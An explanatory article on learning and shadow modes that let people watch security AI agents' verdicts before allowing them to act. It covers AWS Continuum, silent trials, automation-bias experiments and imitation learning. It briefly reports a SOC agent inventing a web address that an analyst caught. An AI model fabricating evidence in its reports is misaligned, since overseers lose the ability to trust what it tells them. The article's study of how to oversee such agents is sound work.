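# Learning mode for security tools: observing human decisions before an automated system may act

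## What a learning mode is and why security tools have one

A learning mode is a period in which a security tool observes the decisions people make and produces its own verdicts on the same cases but is not allowed to act on them. The tool's owner then compares the two sets of decisions and decides whether to move the tool to enforcement, where it carries out some decisions without prior human approval. The tool, also called an agent, may be a simple classifier, which sorts cases into categories, or a language model that can search logs and query other systems.

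Most of these agents work in or alongside a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. The mistakes a SOC can make, and their consequences, are the reason for holding an agent back.

### One alert, from detection to closure

Suppose a word processor on an accountant's laptop starts a script that downloads a file from a website nobody in the company has visited before. Malicious documents often do this, so the company has a detection rule that raises an alert, a notice that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. An analyst then triages the alert, which means making the first decision about it, usually whether to close it or escalate it for further investigation.

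To decide, the analyst checks what the script contains, who sent the document, whether other laptops have contacted the same site, and what the accountant's account did in the minutes that followed. Software now gathers some of this evidence. According to *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, a new GuardDuty feature examines a finding's context, related activity from the last 90 days, the affected resources and known threat indicators, then offers a disposition with a confidence score. A disposition is the recorded outcome of a decision on an alert, such as "closed as benign" or "escalated".

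If the script turns out to belong to a new invoicing add-in, the alert was a false positive and the analyst closes it. If the file is malware, the analyst escalates the case and may also take a response action, a step that changes something in the live environment, such as cutting the laptop off from the network or disabling the accountant's account. If the analyst mistakes malware for the add-in and closes the alert, the result is a missed threat.

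Wrongly closing an alert leaves an intruder inside while the company's records list the case as harmless. The damage may appear months later, and the analyst who closed the alert may never hear of it. A wrong block usually does less damage, but the effect is immediate. The accountant cannot finish the month's books, or, if the blocked machine runs the online shop, customers cannot buy anything, and someone calls within minutes. Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes*, a French press report, describes how security teams whose data is scattered across several tools either overreact and cut off production or let a real intrusion through.

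How suspicious an alert must be to justify a block depends on how much harm a missed threat would do compared with a needless block. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, M the harm from missing it and B the harm from blocking a harmless machine, and assume that a block stops a real threat completely. Blocking does less harm on average when p × M > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + M). Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed intrusion on the laptop would do fifty times as much harm as a needless block. The analyst should then isolate the laptop at any probability above about 2 percent. If a needless block on a payment server would do as much harm as the intrusion, the threshold there is 50 percent.

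So the right action for the same evidence can differ between machines, and no log file contains the values of M and B. Experienced analysts know roughly what these values are, but a newly installed agent does not, which is one reason to have it watch the analysts before it acts. Another is that an analyst who misjudges the invoicing add-in isolates one laptop, while an agent that makes the same mistake may isolate every laptop in the finance department before anyone notices the first.

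### Controls that log without blocking

Administrators were running security controls without letting them block anything long before language models. SELinux, a Linux component that governs which programs may use which files and services, has a permissive mode that logs the accesses its policy forbids but lets them go ahead, as Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* explains. For a machine that previously ran without SELinux, Red Hat advises administrators to start in permissive mode, check the log for denials, have the system relabel its files, and switch to enforcing mode if there are no denials. A denial may come from an attack, or from a legitimate program for which the policy has a missing or incorrect rule. Administrators want to find the second kind before enforcing mode blocks the program.

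Permissive mode has two drawbacks that reappear in newer tools. It does not protect the machine while it is on, and its log is an imperfect guide to what would happen in enforcing mode. Red Hat gives the example of an application that tries to read a forbidden directory. In enforcing mode, the first denial may stop the application, but in permissive mode the application continues into the directory and generates further denials for the files it reads there. The log can therefore include denials that would not occur in enforcing mode. However, Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes* notes that an administrator can leave single domains (SELinux's term for the confined environments in which processes run) in permissive mode while the rest of the system stays in enforcing mode.

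AppArmor, another Linux access control, has a similar complain mode that applies to one program's profile at a time. Web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and drop those that look like attacks, commonly have a detect-only setting. None of these controls learns from what it logs. The administrator uses the log to find where the rules are wrong, and the rules stay the same until a person changes them.

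In the open-source firewall open-appsec, the model itself changes during the trial. According to open-appsec's *Track Learning and Move From Learn/Detect to Prevent*, a new website starts in Learn/Detect mode while the engine builds a baseline of how people use the application, which takes about two to three days with substantial traffic. The engine moves through levels named after stages of schooling. In one example, it is at Kindergarten and needs 999 more requests and six more hours to reach Primary School. At the Graduate level, open-appsec recommends switching to Prevent mode, perhaps at first only for the most critical events, so that the firewall starts blocking. Before the switch, the administrator reviews serious events from the last day or two and adds exceptions for traffic the engine has misclassified.

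According to open-appsec, the level rises with elapsed time, the amount of traffic, the number of sources the administrator has marked as trusted, the amount of feedback on the engine's suggestions, and some unspecified model parameters. Nearly all the named factors measure the quantity of input, so they are good evidence that the engine has had enough input to learn how the application is normally used, but weaker evidence that it will recognise an attack. The administrator checks for actual mistakes by reviewing recent events.

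### Learning from what people decide

A firewall that learns from traffic is, roughly, estimating how usual a request is for a given application. An agent that learns from analysts instead estimates P(d | x), the probability that an analyst will make decision d when faced with evidence x. Each training example for the firewall is a request, while each example for the agent pairs what the analyst could know about a case with what the analyst then did.

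A company's analysts might close alerts about sign-ins from Lisbon when the employee has a trip in the calendar, but escalate them regardless of travel when the employee works in payroll. This is a decision policy, a rule that maps what is known about a case to a decision. In many teams, nobody has ever written it down. A sign-in log can show that connections from Lisbon are rare, but learning the policy requires a record of the analysts' decisions.

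The two kinds of tool overlap somewhat. open-appsec's engine sometimes prompts the administrator to mark an event as malicious or benign, and learns from the reply. But the engine selects those events, and the administrator may ignore the prompts, since the engine can also learn without them. In the newer kind of learning mode, the agent learns from decisions people already make in the course of their work, so examples are plentiful. This also creates a different risk, because an agent that faithfully reproduces its analysts' decisions may reproduce their mistakes too.

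Alert triage supplies the most examples, since a SOC does it all day and its ticketing system already stores the dispositions. Containment follows triage and involves deciding whether to isolate a machine or suspend an account, and for how long. These decisions are rarer, and the harm from a wrong one depends heavily on how easily somebody can reverse it. A third candidate is vulnerability handling, where a team decides which flaws to address first and whether to patch the code, change a network rule or accept the risk. A fourth is access requests, where a manager or administrator grants an employee permission to use a system, refuses it or grants something narrower. Complaints are a poor guide to which access decisions were right, because a refusal draws one the same day, while the consequences of an overly broad grant may stay hidden until someone misuses the account.

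### AWS Continuum's two modes

AWS Continuum, which AWS (2026) announced on 17 June, applies the language of learning and enforcing to repairing vulnerabilities. AWS argues that AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can now find flaws so quickly that the backlog grows exponentially, and that the old routine of collecting data and watching dashboards no longer keeps up. Continuum takes in a customer's existing backlog and adds findings from its own scan. It ranks each finding by whether the affected component is in use and reachable, and by how an attack on it would affect the business. It then builds a working exploit in an isolated environment to prove the flaw is real, and recommends a network change, a policy change or a patch.

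The product "starts in learn mode with a human in the loop", in AWS's words, and gives its reasoning with every recommendation. As customers gain confidence, they can switch it to "enforce mode", where it increasingly automates repairs according to categories and risk profiles they define. For instance, a customer could allow automatic network changes on test servers but require review of every patch to the payment system.

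AWS describes a learning mode in which people review the tool's recommendations, not one in which the tool silently watches engineers fix vulnerabilities, forms its own verdicts and compares them with the engineers' choices afterwards. The press read the announcement the same way. The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security* reports that the learning mode requires human sign-off, and Help Net Security's *AWS Continuum brings AI models to code vulnerability management* (2026) reports that a human reviews the tool's work. A later AWS product page states more plainly that Continuum starts by proposing actions for a human to approve. The announcement gives no agreement threshold (how often the tool and its reviewers should reach the same decision before a customer changes modes), no minimum number of cases, and no account of how a rejected recommendation affects the next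 one. Customers change modes when they are confident in the tool, and AWS leaves them to work out what that confidence should rest on.

The module for code vulnerabilities left preview in October, and by December AWS described its output as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers can review before merging. A newer module, in preview since 1 December, responds to attacks in progress. According to Clubic, it can isolate resources and quarantine credentials, and customers can give it more freedom as they use it. Clubic also reports that the code module scored 89 percent on CyberGym-E2E, a test that requires a tool to find a flaw in a real project, demonstrate it with a working attack and repair it without breaking the project's own tests. The article does not name who ran the test. Even if the score is accurate, it measures technical skill, and a customer could not infer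 from it whether the tool would choose the same repairs, on the same machines and at the same hour, as the customer's own engineers.

Similar products are on sale or in development. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, Katie Norton of the research firm IDC lists Google Cloud, GitHub, GitLab, Harness and Datadog among the companies with comparable features, though she places agentic versions between the early-adopter and early-majority stages.

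Not everyone in the trade accepts that enforce mode is a continuation of learn mode. Erez Metula (2026), in *Learn Mode and Enforce Mode Are Sold in the Same Breath*, welcomes an agent that finds and proposes while a person decides, but rejects one that acts alone on production systems. He points out that an exploit is code that changes the state of the system it runs on. An automatic fix may take down a customer-facing service at peak hour, and he argues that a person will have to answer for that because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. He also doubts that a machine understands the business risk of changing a given system. Metula runs a company of penetration testers, who attack clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses. He therefore has a commercial interest in human judgement, although he says that his own platform automates much of the work.

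Part of this does not apply to Continuum, because AWS runs the exploits in a sandbox, away from production, and promises a way to roll back fixes "where feasible". The point about fixes still holds, since a fix does nothing useful until it reaches the live system. Metula cites no incident in support of his distinction, but there is a stronger argument for it than the ones he gives. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 fixes in learn mode, 30 of them would break something, and reviewers stop 27 of those 30. Three bad fixes get through, so the customer sees a failure rate of 0.3 percent. That rate reflects the tool and its reviewers together, and the same tool without reviewers would have a failure rate of 3 percent.

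A customer can avoid that trap by judging the tool on how many of its proposals reviewers rejected, rather than on outages, provided the reviewers were paying attention. To that extent, AWS may be right that experience in the first mode can justify the second for some categories of repair. Metula's own rule, that a person should always decide what to do with a finding, also has a drawback. According to Clubic, AWS claims that attackers now exploit a flaw within minutes of its discovery, compared with hours a few months earlier. AWS uses that claim to sell a product, but if the claim is even roughly correct, waiting until morning for approval leaves the flaw open to attack all night.

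### Three arrangements short of enforcement

"Human in the loop" can describe several ways of working, and they produce different evidence about the agent. In a silent shadow, the analyst investigates the accountant's laptop and decides what to do without any input from the agent, which records its own verdict where the analyst can't see it. In advisory mode, the analyst first sees a recommendation, such as "escalate, probable malware", and then personally makes the decision and carries it out. With approval before each action, the agent prepares a specific step, such as isolating the laptop for four hours, and performs it only after a person agrees.

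| Arrangement | What the analyst sees before deciding | Who carries out the action | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent shadow | The case alone | The analyst | Two separate verdicts on the same case |
| Advisory mode | The case and the agent's recommendation | The analyst | A recommendation, and a decision that may reflect it |
| Approval before each action | The case and the action the agent proposes | The agent, once it has approval | A proposal and a yes or no |

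Zeltser's *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for heads of security teams, defines five levels of autonomy. Advisory mode matches level 1, where the AI drafts and a person acts, and approval before action matches level 2, where the AI acts after approval. The scale has no separate level for a silent shadow, which is reasonable because it is based on who does the work. In a silent shadow, a person does all the work, as at level 0, and the agent doesn't affect how anyone handles the alert.

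It makes a large difference for judging the agent. When an analyst approves a proposed isolation, the approval does not show whether the analyst would have isolated the laptop without the proposal, merely watched it or closed the alert. Advisory mode records a full decision, but the analyst makes it after seeing a suggestion that may have swayed it. The silent shadow avoids both problems, but while it lasts, the company pays for an agent that gives its analysts no help. That may be partly why a commercial product such as Continuum starts with proposals, which are useful from the first day.

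## Recording human decisions without influencing them

Running the agent silently alongside the analyst is worthwhile only if their verdicts on each case stay independent. The company has to hide the agent's verdict from the analyst and also the analyst's notes from the agent, because the agent could otherwise copy the answer from them.

### Building the record

When an analyst opens the case for the alert on the accountant's laptop, the logging software starts recording and saves a copy of the information the company has at that moment: the text of the script, the sender of the document, the other machines that have contacted the website, and the account's activity so far. The agent works from this copy because the original sources keep changing. For example, a website that was unknown at 9:30 may be on many blocklists by noon.

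The software must then store the agent's verdict with a timestamp before the analyst decides, where the analyst cannot see it and nobody can edit it. The agent must have no access to the ticket's notes while it works, and its tools should be read-only. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for a university SOC. It could retrieve tickets and query logs but could not close a ticket or disable an account, so the only harm from a failed run was a wasted investigation.

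Analysts can sometimes infer the agent's verdict even when it isn't on their screen. If the software puts the cases the agent rates as suspicious at the top of the queue, analysts will soon learn that a place at the top means the agent suspects the case. A severity label that the agent can adjust reveals the verdict just as easily.

When the analyst finishes, the software records the disposition, any response action, the reason and the time spent. Time spent is hard to record accurately. In the SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, no system logged when an analyst started working on a ticket by hand. For tickets that went through their agent, the interval from loading to closing ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, because the clock kept running through other alerts, handovers and the end of shifts. A useful log counts only the time the analyst actively worked on the case.

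Finally, the software joins the agent's entry and the analyst's entry by case number. With invented details, the joined record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Time written |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 48213: word processor started a script on a finance laptop | 09:12 |
| Evidence copy | Script text, sender, website contacts over 90 days, account activity up to 09:31 | 09:31 |
| Agent version | Model and instructions, version 14 | 09:31 |
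| Agent's verdict | Escalate; isolate the laptop for four hours; confidence 0.71 | 09:32 |
| Verdict visible to analyst | No | 09:32 |
| Analyst's disposition | Closed as benign | 09:44 |
| Response action | None | 09:44 |
| Reason | Known business software: "new invoicing add-in, finance confirmed" | 09:44 |
| Evidence the analyst added | Telephone call to the finance department | 09:44 |
| Active time | 8 minutes | 09:44 |
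| Later findings | Empty | |

The agent's disagreement with the analyst doesn't mean it reasoned badly, because the analyst telephoned the finance department and the agent could not. To find out whether the call explains the difference, the company can later rerun the agent on everything the analyst had by 09:44. It should interpret the result carefully, because the things an analyst chose to look up hint at what the analyst suspected. For example, an analyst who asks for a copy of the laptop's memory already suspects malware.

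People may also behave differently because software is timing them. Analysts may hurry if they expect managers to compare minutes per ticket, and they may write defensively if they expect managers to read the reasons for their decisions. Banstola and colleagues kept their agent's logs from everyone employed at the SOC, including managers, but a company that runs its own trial will find that harder to promise.

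### Replaying old tickets

A company with three years of closed tickets could test the agent on those instead of waiting for new ones. It would give the agent each old case without the disposition and compare its answer with the analyst's. Replay can cover thousands of cases in a day, and for some old cases the truth has since come out. But a closed ticket contains much that nobody knew when the analyst decided, and some of it exists only because of that decision.

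Suppose an analyst escalated a sign-in from Lisbon last March and a colleague then disabled the account. An agent that replays the case today looks up the account, finds it disabled and concludes that the sign-in was malicious. Its judgement appears excellent, but it relied on a result of the analyst's decision. Severity fields that analysts raise when they escalate, links to incident reports and a website's current reputation reveal the outcome in much the same way.

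The agent should estimate P(d | xₜ), the probability of the analyst's decision d given the evidence xₜ available when the analyst made it, at time t. A careless replay instead estimates P(d | x_later), where the later evidence includes traces of d itself. An agent can use those traces to predict d almost perfectly and still be useless on a live alert, where they do not exist yet.

The remedy is to give the agent only facts timestamped before the decision. But many systems keep only the latest value of a field. The company then has to drop that field from the replay, even if a live agent would have it, so a replay can also make an agent look worse than it is.

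A live shadow run needs no such reconstruction, and it tests whether the data reaches the agent in the form it requires. A mismatch can badly degrade a model's performance, as Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) found in *The silent trial*. They had trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the old data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. They then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020, while the clinicians treating them could not see its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

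The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the trouble came from the image files. The old images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the score rose to 0.85. Because the team had used those patients to repair the model, it needed to test the repaired model on different ones, and in a second silent trial the model scored 0.91. Replaying the old images would not have revealed the fault. A SOC could have the same problem when a supplier's update renames a log field.

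*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a fall in scores, for a language-model agent that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. The team measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases the agent flags). The agent scored 0.92 for current side effects on old notes, and 0.72 on 884 new notes during three months of silent running. The second figure also includes the agent's labels for severity, cause and certainty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The team attributes the decline to changes in how clinicians write notes and to a wider mix of cases.

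### Why the verdict has to stay hidden

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. In triage, a wrong suggestion of "benign" is more dangerous than a wrong suggestion of "malicious", because accepting "benign" closes the case.

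Accepting a suggestion is also less work than disputing it. An analyst who accepts "benign" can move to the next alert, but one who disagrees has to investigate. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

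Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than other people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the studies that gave experts a task from their own work found weak evidence of bias or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the West Point military academy had about 60 percent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task.

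The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), and a wrong judgement for correct advice in 29. Based on these results, a company might reasonably expect experienced security analysts to resist bad suggestions most of the time.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

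Microsoft sells an agent that triages emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025) tested it for the company in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigning 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. The control group of 52 saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email, a short explanation and a statement of the agent's accuracy. Emails the agent classified as malicious came first in their queue. The "blind" group of 59 saw emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had produced it.

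Each participant classified 25 emails as malicious or not and could not go back. They worked from fixed folders of screenshots, text files and sanitised attachments, so the evidence could not change during the task. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correct verdict on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

The emails were drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which expert graders judged malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono could not see how analysts handle wrong advice without planting mistakes. He reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached a plausible false explanation. Each queue contained four malicious emails correctly flagged, 19 harmless emails correctly passed, and two emails with reversed verdicts: a harmless one shown as flagged and a malicious one shown as passed.

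Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and that F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures are estimates for the workflow in Microsoft's product, where the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. The participants did not follow this workflow, so Bono combined the aware group's verdicts on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others, using its perfect record on the original 93.

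For a less favorable case, Bono assumed that a fifth of emails were malicious and that the agent had 80 percent precision and recall, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The speed gain fell to 3.1 times. With the less accurate agent, recall did not differ significantly from the control group's. In both this case and the best case, he attributes 83 percent of the speed gain to removing emails from the queue and 17 percent to the verdicts and explanations.

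For a learning mode, the comparison of how often people reached the same verdict as the agent matters more:

| Agent's verdict | Aware group, same verdict | Control group, same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, planted mistake | 46% | 17% |

Seeing a "malicious" verdict made little difference, and neither gap in the first two rows is statistically significant. Analysts seem to have taken that verdict as a reason to look harder, since the aware group spent 53 percent longer on malicious emails than the control group did. The effect was large when the verdict was "not malicious". The aware group agreed with the agent far more often when it was right, but also missed 46 percent of the planted attacks (about 26 of 56 analysts, each of whom saw one attack), compared with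 17 percent in the control group (about 9 of 52).

That is a small sample, and Bono made up the planted explanations. The order of the queue may also have affected the result. The aware group saw its planted attack only after five flagged emails, while the control group could see one at any point. The blind group could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono breaks down the results by type of verdict only for the other two groups.

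Bono concludes that people add little protection by reviewing emails the agent has passed, because they mostly agree with the agent. That is debatable, since his own figures show that more than half of the aware group caught the attack the agent appeared to pass. In the product's workflow, nobody would have reviewed that email. Reviewers would have to read 20 emails to find one attack about half the time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attack would do.

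The same figures show what a visible verdict does to the agreement rate, the share of cases on which agent and analyst reach the same decision. Weighting each percentage by the number of such emails in a queue gives:

Aware: (4 × 0.88 + 1 × 0.54 + 19 × 0.86 + 1 × 0.46) / 25 ≈ 83%

Control: (4 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.48 + 19 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.17) / 25 ≈ 65%

So the same agent verdicts would match the analysts' decisions about 83 percent of the time in advisory mode and about 65 percent in silent shadow mode. Part of the gap comes from good advice, because the control group wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails and the agent helped many people avoid that mistake. But a company deciding whether to trust the agent wants to know how often its analysts would have reached the same verdict unaided, and advisory mode overstates that.

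It also hides missed attacks, the mistakes the company most needs to find. When the agent labeled an attack benign, 83 percent of the control group disagreed, compared with 54 percent of those who had seen its verdict. Each disagreement is a chance to notice the missed attack. A company with only advisory-mode data should assume that its agreement rate is too high, probably most of all for cases the agent labels benign.

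Adding a second reviewer doesn't remove the system's influence if that reviewer also sees its verdict. Gallifant and colleagues had 17 clinical research staff review 20 notes, some with the agent's output and some without. When the staff saw the output, their agreement on severity (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Their accuracy on severity rose only from 80.0 to 84.3 percent, which was not statistically significant, although accuracy on some other labels improved more clearly. The team thinks the reviewers probably anchored on the agent's suggestions.

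As a compromise, the software could ask for the analyst's decision first and show the agent's verdict afterwards, as in the pathology experiment. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding first among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The software would lock the first decision for the comparison but still let the analyst correct the case, so the company would get some help from the agent during the trial. After a few weeks, however, analysts might learn to anticipate the agent, or put less effort into a first answer because they expect the agent to catch their mistakes. Keeping the agent's verdicts hidden for part of the queue would help show whether this is happening.

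### What the ticket leaves out

A clean log of decisions can still lack the knowledge behind them. Two doctoral students on Banstola's team worked shifts as first-line analysts at the university SOC during 14 months of fieldwork, and the team built its agent around the routine they learned there. For the last four months, experienced colleagues could use the agent in advisory mode on live tickets, and six of them did so on 108 tickets. They chose which tickets to bring and read the agent's draft before closing them, so Banstola and colleagues warn against treating these analysts as independent judges of its accuracy.

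The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 98 tickets, but their verdict matched the agent's on only 72. Much of the difference came from 40 cases the agent called uncertain, 26 of which the analysts closed as benign. A single detection rule produced 15 of those 26. It fires when a device connects to a default address of Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Each alert looks odd on its own, but the analysts knew that students at this university run their own devices and that a student setting up a tunnel is ordinary. That knowledge settled the alerts, and none of the agent's tools could retrieve it.

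An agent that learned only from those dispositions might conclude that tunnel alerts are harmless. The analysts' reasoning was narrower and would not cover a tunnel from the payroll server. A reason field could capture that reasoning if an analyst wrote "student device, tunnels are common here", but a busy analyst may well pick "benign activity" from a menu.

In advisory mode, the recorded reason may not be the analyst's own. On 35 of the 108 tickets, the closing report contained the agent's draft text word for word. On 26, the analyst deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing, so the report doesn't show any doubt. On 12, the analyst filled in missing details about the device, the user or the data sent, because the agent's tools had returned no data. Banstola and colleagues could see these changes only because they had kept the agent's transcripts to compare with the filed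 tickets.

Their analysts sometimes overruled the agent. They removed the recommended action from 34 reports, and one analyst caught an invented web address by asking the agent where it had come from. In seven cases the agent labelled the activity malicious in its draft and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers count one of these as a clear error by the agent and the other six as judgement calls. Five of those six depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation against a suspicious signature. The dispositions record what the analysts decided in each case, but the rule they applied has to be inferred.

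### Silent trials in hospitals and shadow mode in cars

Medicine and driving have methods similar to the silent shadow. A clinical silent trial uses the same blinding, since clinicians treat patients as usual without seeing the model's stored predictions. How much researchers can learn depends on where the right answer comes from. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compared predictions of length of stay, made on admission, with the actual length of stay for 1,052 admissions at a children's hospital. Kwong and colleagues used a less independent measure. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child ended up having surgery for it, and whether to operate was itself a clinical decision. A SOC that uses "escalated" as the right answer is also comparing predictions with a human decision.

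*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, suggests using a silent phase to check data availability, timing, calibration and the volume of alerts. It calls for a later study with a comparison group to find out whether patients fare better, because agreement with past decisions cannot show this. Hospitals have no common standard for the silent phase, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that methods still vary between studies.

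*A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes a shadow mode for driving, in which a person drives while the automated system receives the real sensor data and plans its own path but has no control over the vehicle. In one design the paper discusses, software compares the planned path with the driver's and keeps the scene for further checks if they differ by more than a set distance. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a similar "ghost mode", in which the software runs while its connections to the steering and brakes are electronically separated.

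Carmakers use shadow mode largely to find and collect useful data. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes Tesla using it to select data from cars already on the road, and *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats the driver's decisions as a training signal. A SOC can select cases in a similar way and have people review disagreements first. It still has to keep the cases where agent and analyst agreed, because it needs the total number of cases to calculate an agreement rate.

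Driving also shows a limit of this kind of observation. The recording shows how other road users reacted to the human driver, not how they would have reacted if the car had followed the automated system's planned path. Weber and colleagues give the example of a planned manoeuvre that ends in a virtual collision only because the other vehicle in the recording cannot respond to it. They propose simulating the other road users once the planned path departs from the driver's, but the results then depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

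An intruder also reacts to what the defender does. If the accountant's file had been malware, and the analyst had left the laptop connected when the agent would have isolated it at 09:32, the company could not tell from the log whether isolation would have stopped the attack or sent the intruder to another machine. If aᵢ is the action the analyst took in case i, and Yᵢ(a) is what would follow from action a, the record contains at best Yᵢ(aᵢ), and for closed alerts even that is often missing. That outcome shows how the agent's choice would have turned out only if the agent chose the same action. If it chose a different action bᵢ, the company needs Yᵢ(bᵢ), which never happened. The shadow run therefore provides the least information about consequences in the cases where enforcement would change what happens.

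This limit applies only to the consequences of actions. Whether the file was malware, for example, does not depend on what anyone did with the laptop, so an investigator may be able to settle it later. For consequences, *AI as an intervention* recommends a separate method, off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different decision policy would have performed. This method needs comparable cases in which somebody took the action the agent prefers. If nobody at the company has ever isolated a payment server, three years of logs contain no example of what happens when someone does.

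## Learning a decision policy from past decisions

A log of cases and decisions is also training material. The simplest way to use it is imitation learning, in which an algorithm searches for the decision policy whose answers come closest to the analysts'. Suppose the log holds n cases, where xᵢ is the evidence the analyst had in case i and dᵢ is the disposition. The algorithm chooses the policy π with the lowest average loss:

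(1/n) × [ℓ(π(x₁), d₁) + ℓ(π(x₂), d₂) + … + ℓ(π(xₙ), dₙ)]

The loss ℓ is the penalty for answering π(xᵢ) when the analyst chose dᵢ. If the penalty is 0 for the same answer and 1 for a different one, the average loss is the share of cases on which agent and analyst differ, or one minus the agreement rate. The formula doesn't take into account whether the alert was a real attack, so the agent learns to imitate the analysts' decisions whether or not they were right.

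When analysts treat the same evidence differently, the policy with the lowest loss always gives the most common answer. If they closed 70 of 100 near-identical sign-in alerts from Lisbon and escalated 30, the agent will close all 100. Real teams can disagree more than that. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), three analysts at an Indonesian telecoms operator triaged the same 2,000 alerts. One escalated 62 percent, another 24 percent and the third 17 percent. An agent trained on their pooled decisions would follow a policy that none of them uses.

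A company can weight some disagreements between the agent and its analysts more heavily than others. If closing an alert that an analyst escalated counts 50 times as much as the opposite mistake, the agent should escalate whenever P(escalate | x) is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. This is the same threshold as for isolating the accountant's laptop, but it now applies to the probability that an analyst would escalate rather than the probability that the threat is real. If the whole team mistakes a piece of malware for the invoicing add-in, the probability that an analyst would escalate is close to zero, and the agent will close the alert despite the extra weight.

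### Investigations with several steps

Investigating an alert takes a series of decisions, not just the final one about whether to close it, because the analyst chooses each search based on the last result. An agent needs a record of every step to imitate this, and an ordinary ticket doesn't contain one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, collected several thousand such records from companies' SOCs. Each record lists the analyst's actions, the queries to other systems and their results, and the final decision.

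Another difficulty is that the agent's choices determine what it sees next. If it searches the logs of the wrong laptop, it may get an empty result that no analyst in the training data had to deal with, because they all searched the right laptop. Its next choice is then partly a guess, and a wrong guess leads to a situation even less like those in the training data.

To see how this adds up, let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the agent makes a mistake at a step of the kind analysts reach. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1 steps. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most:

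ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. If each step costs between 0 and 1, J(π) is the expected total cost of the agent's policy and J(π\*) is the expert's, then:

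J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with T². With an error rate of 1 percent, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.09 over three steps and 4 over twenty. If a mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the figures would be 0.03 and 0.2. The danger may therefore be modest in ordinary triage, where the agents that Wei and colleagues built averaged 3.1 queries per alert. It is greater in a long investigation that follows an intruder from machine to machine.

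The bound includes the expert's own cost, J(π\*), even when ε is zero, so perfect imitation guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the analysts.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own demonstrations.
2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
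4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and repeat.

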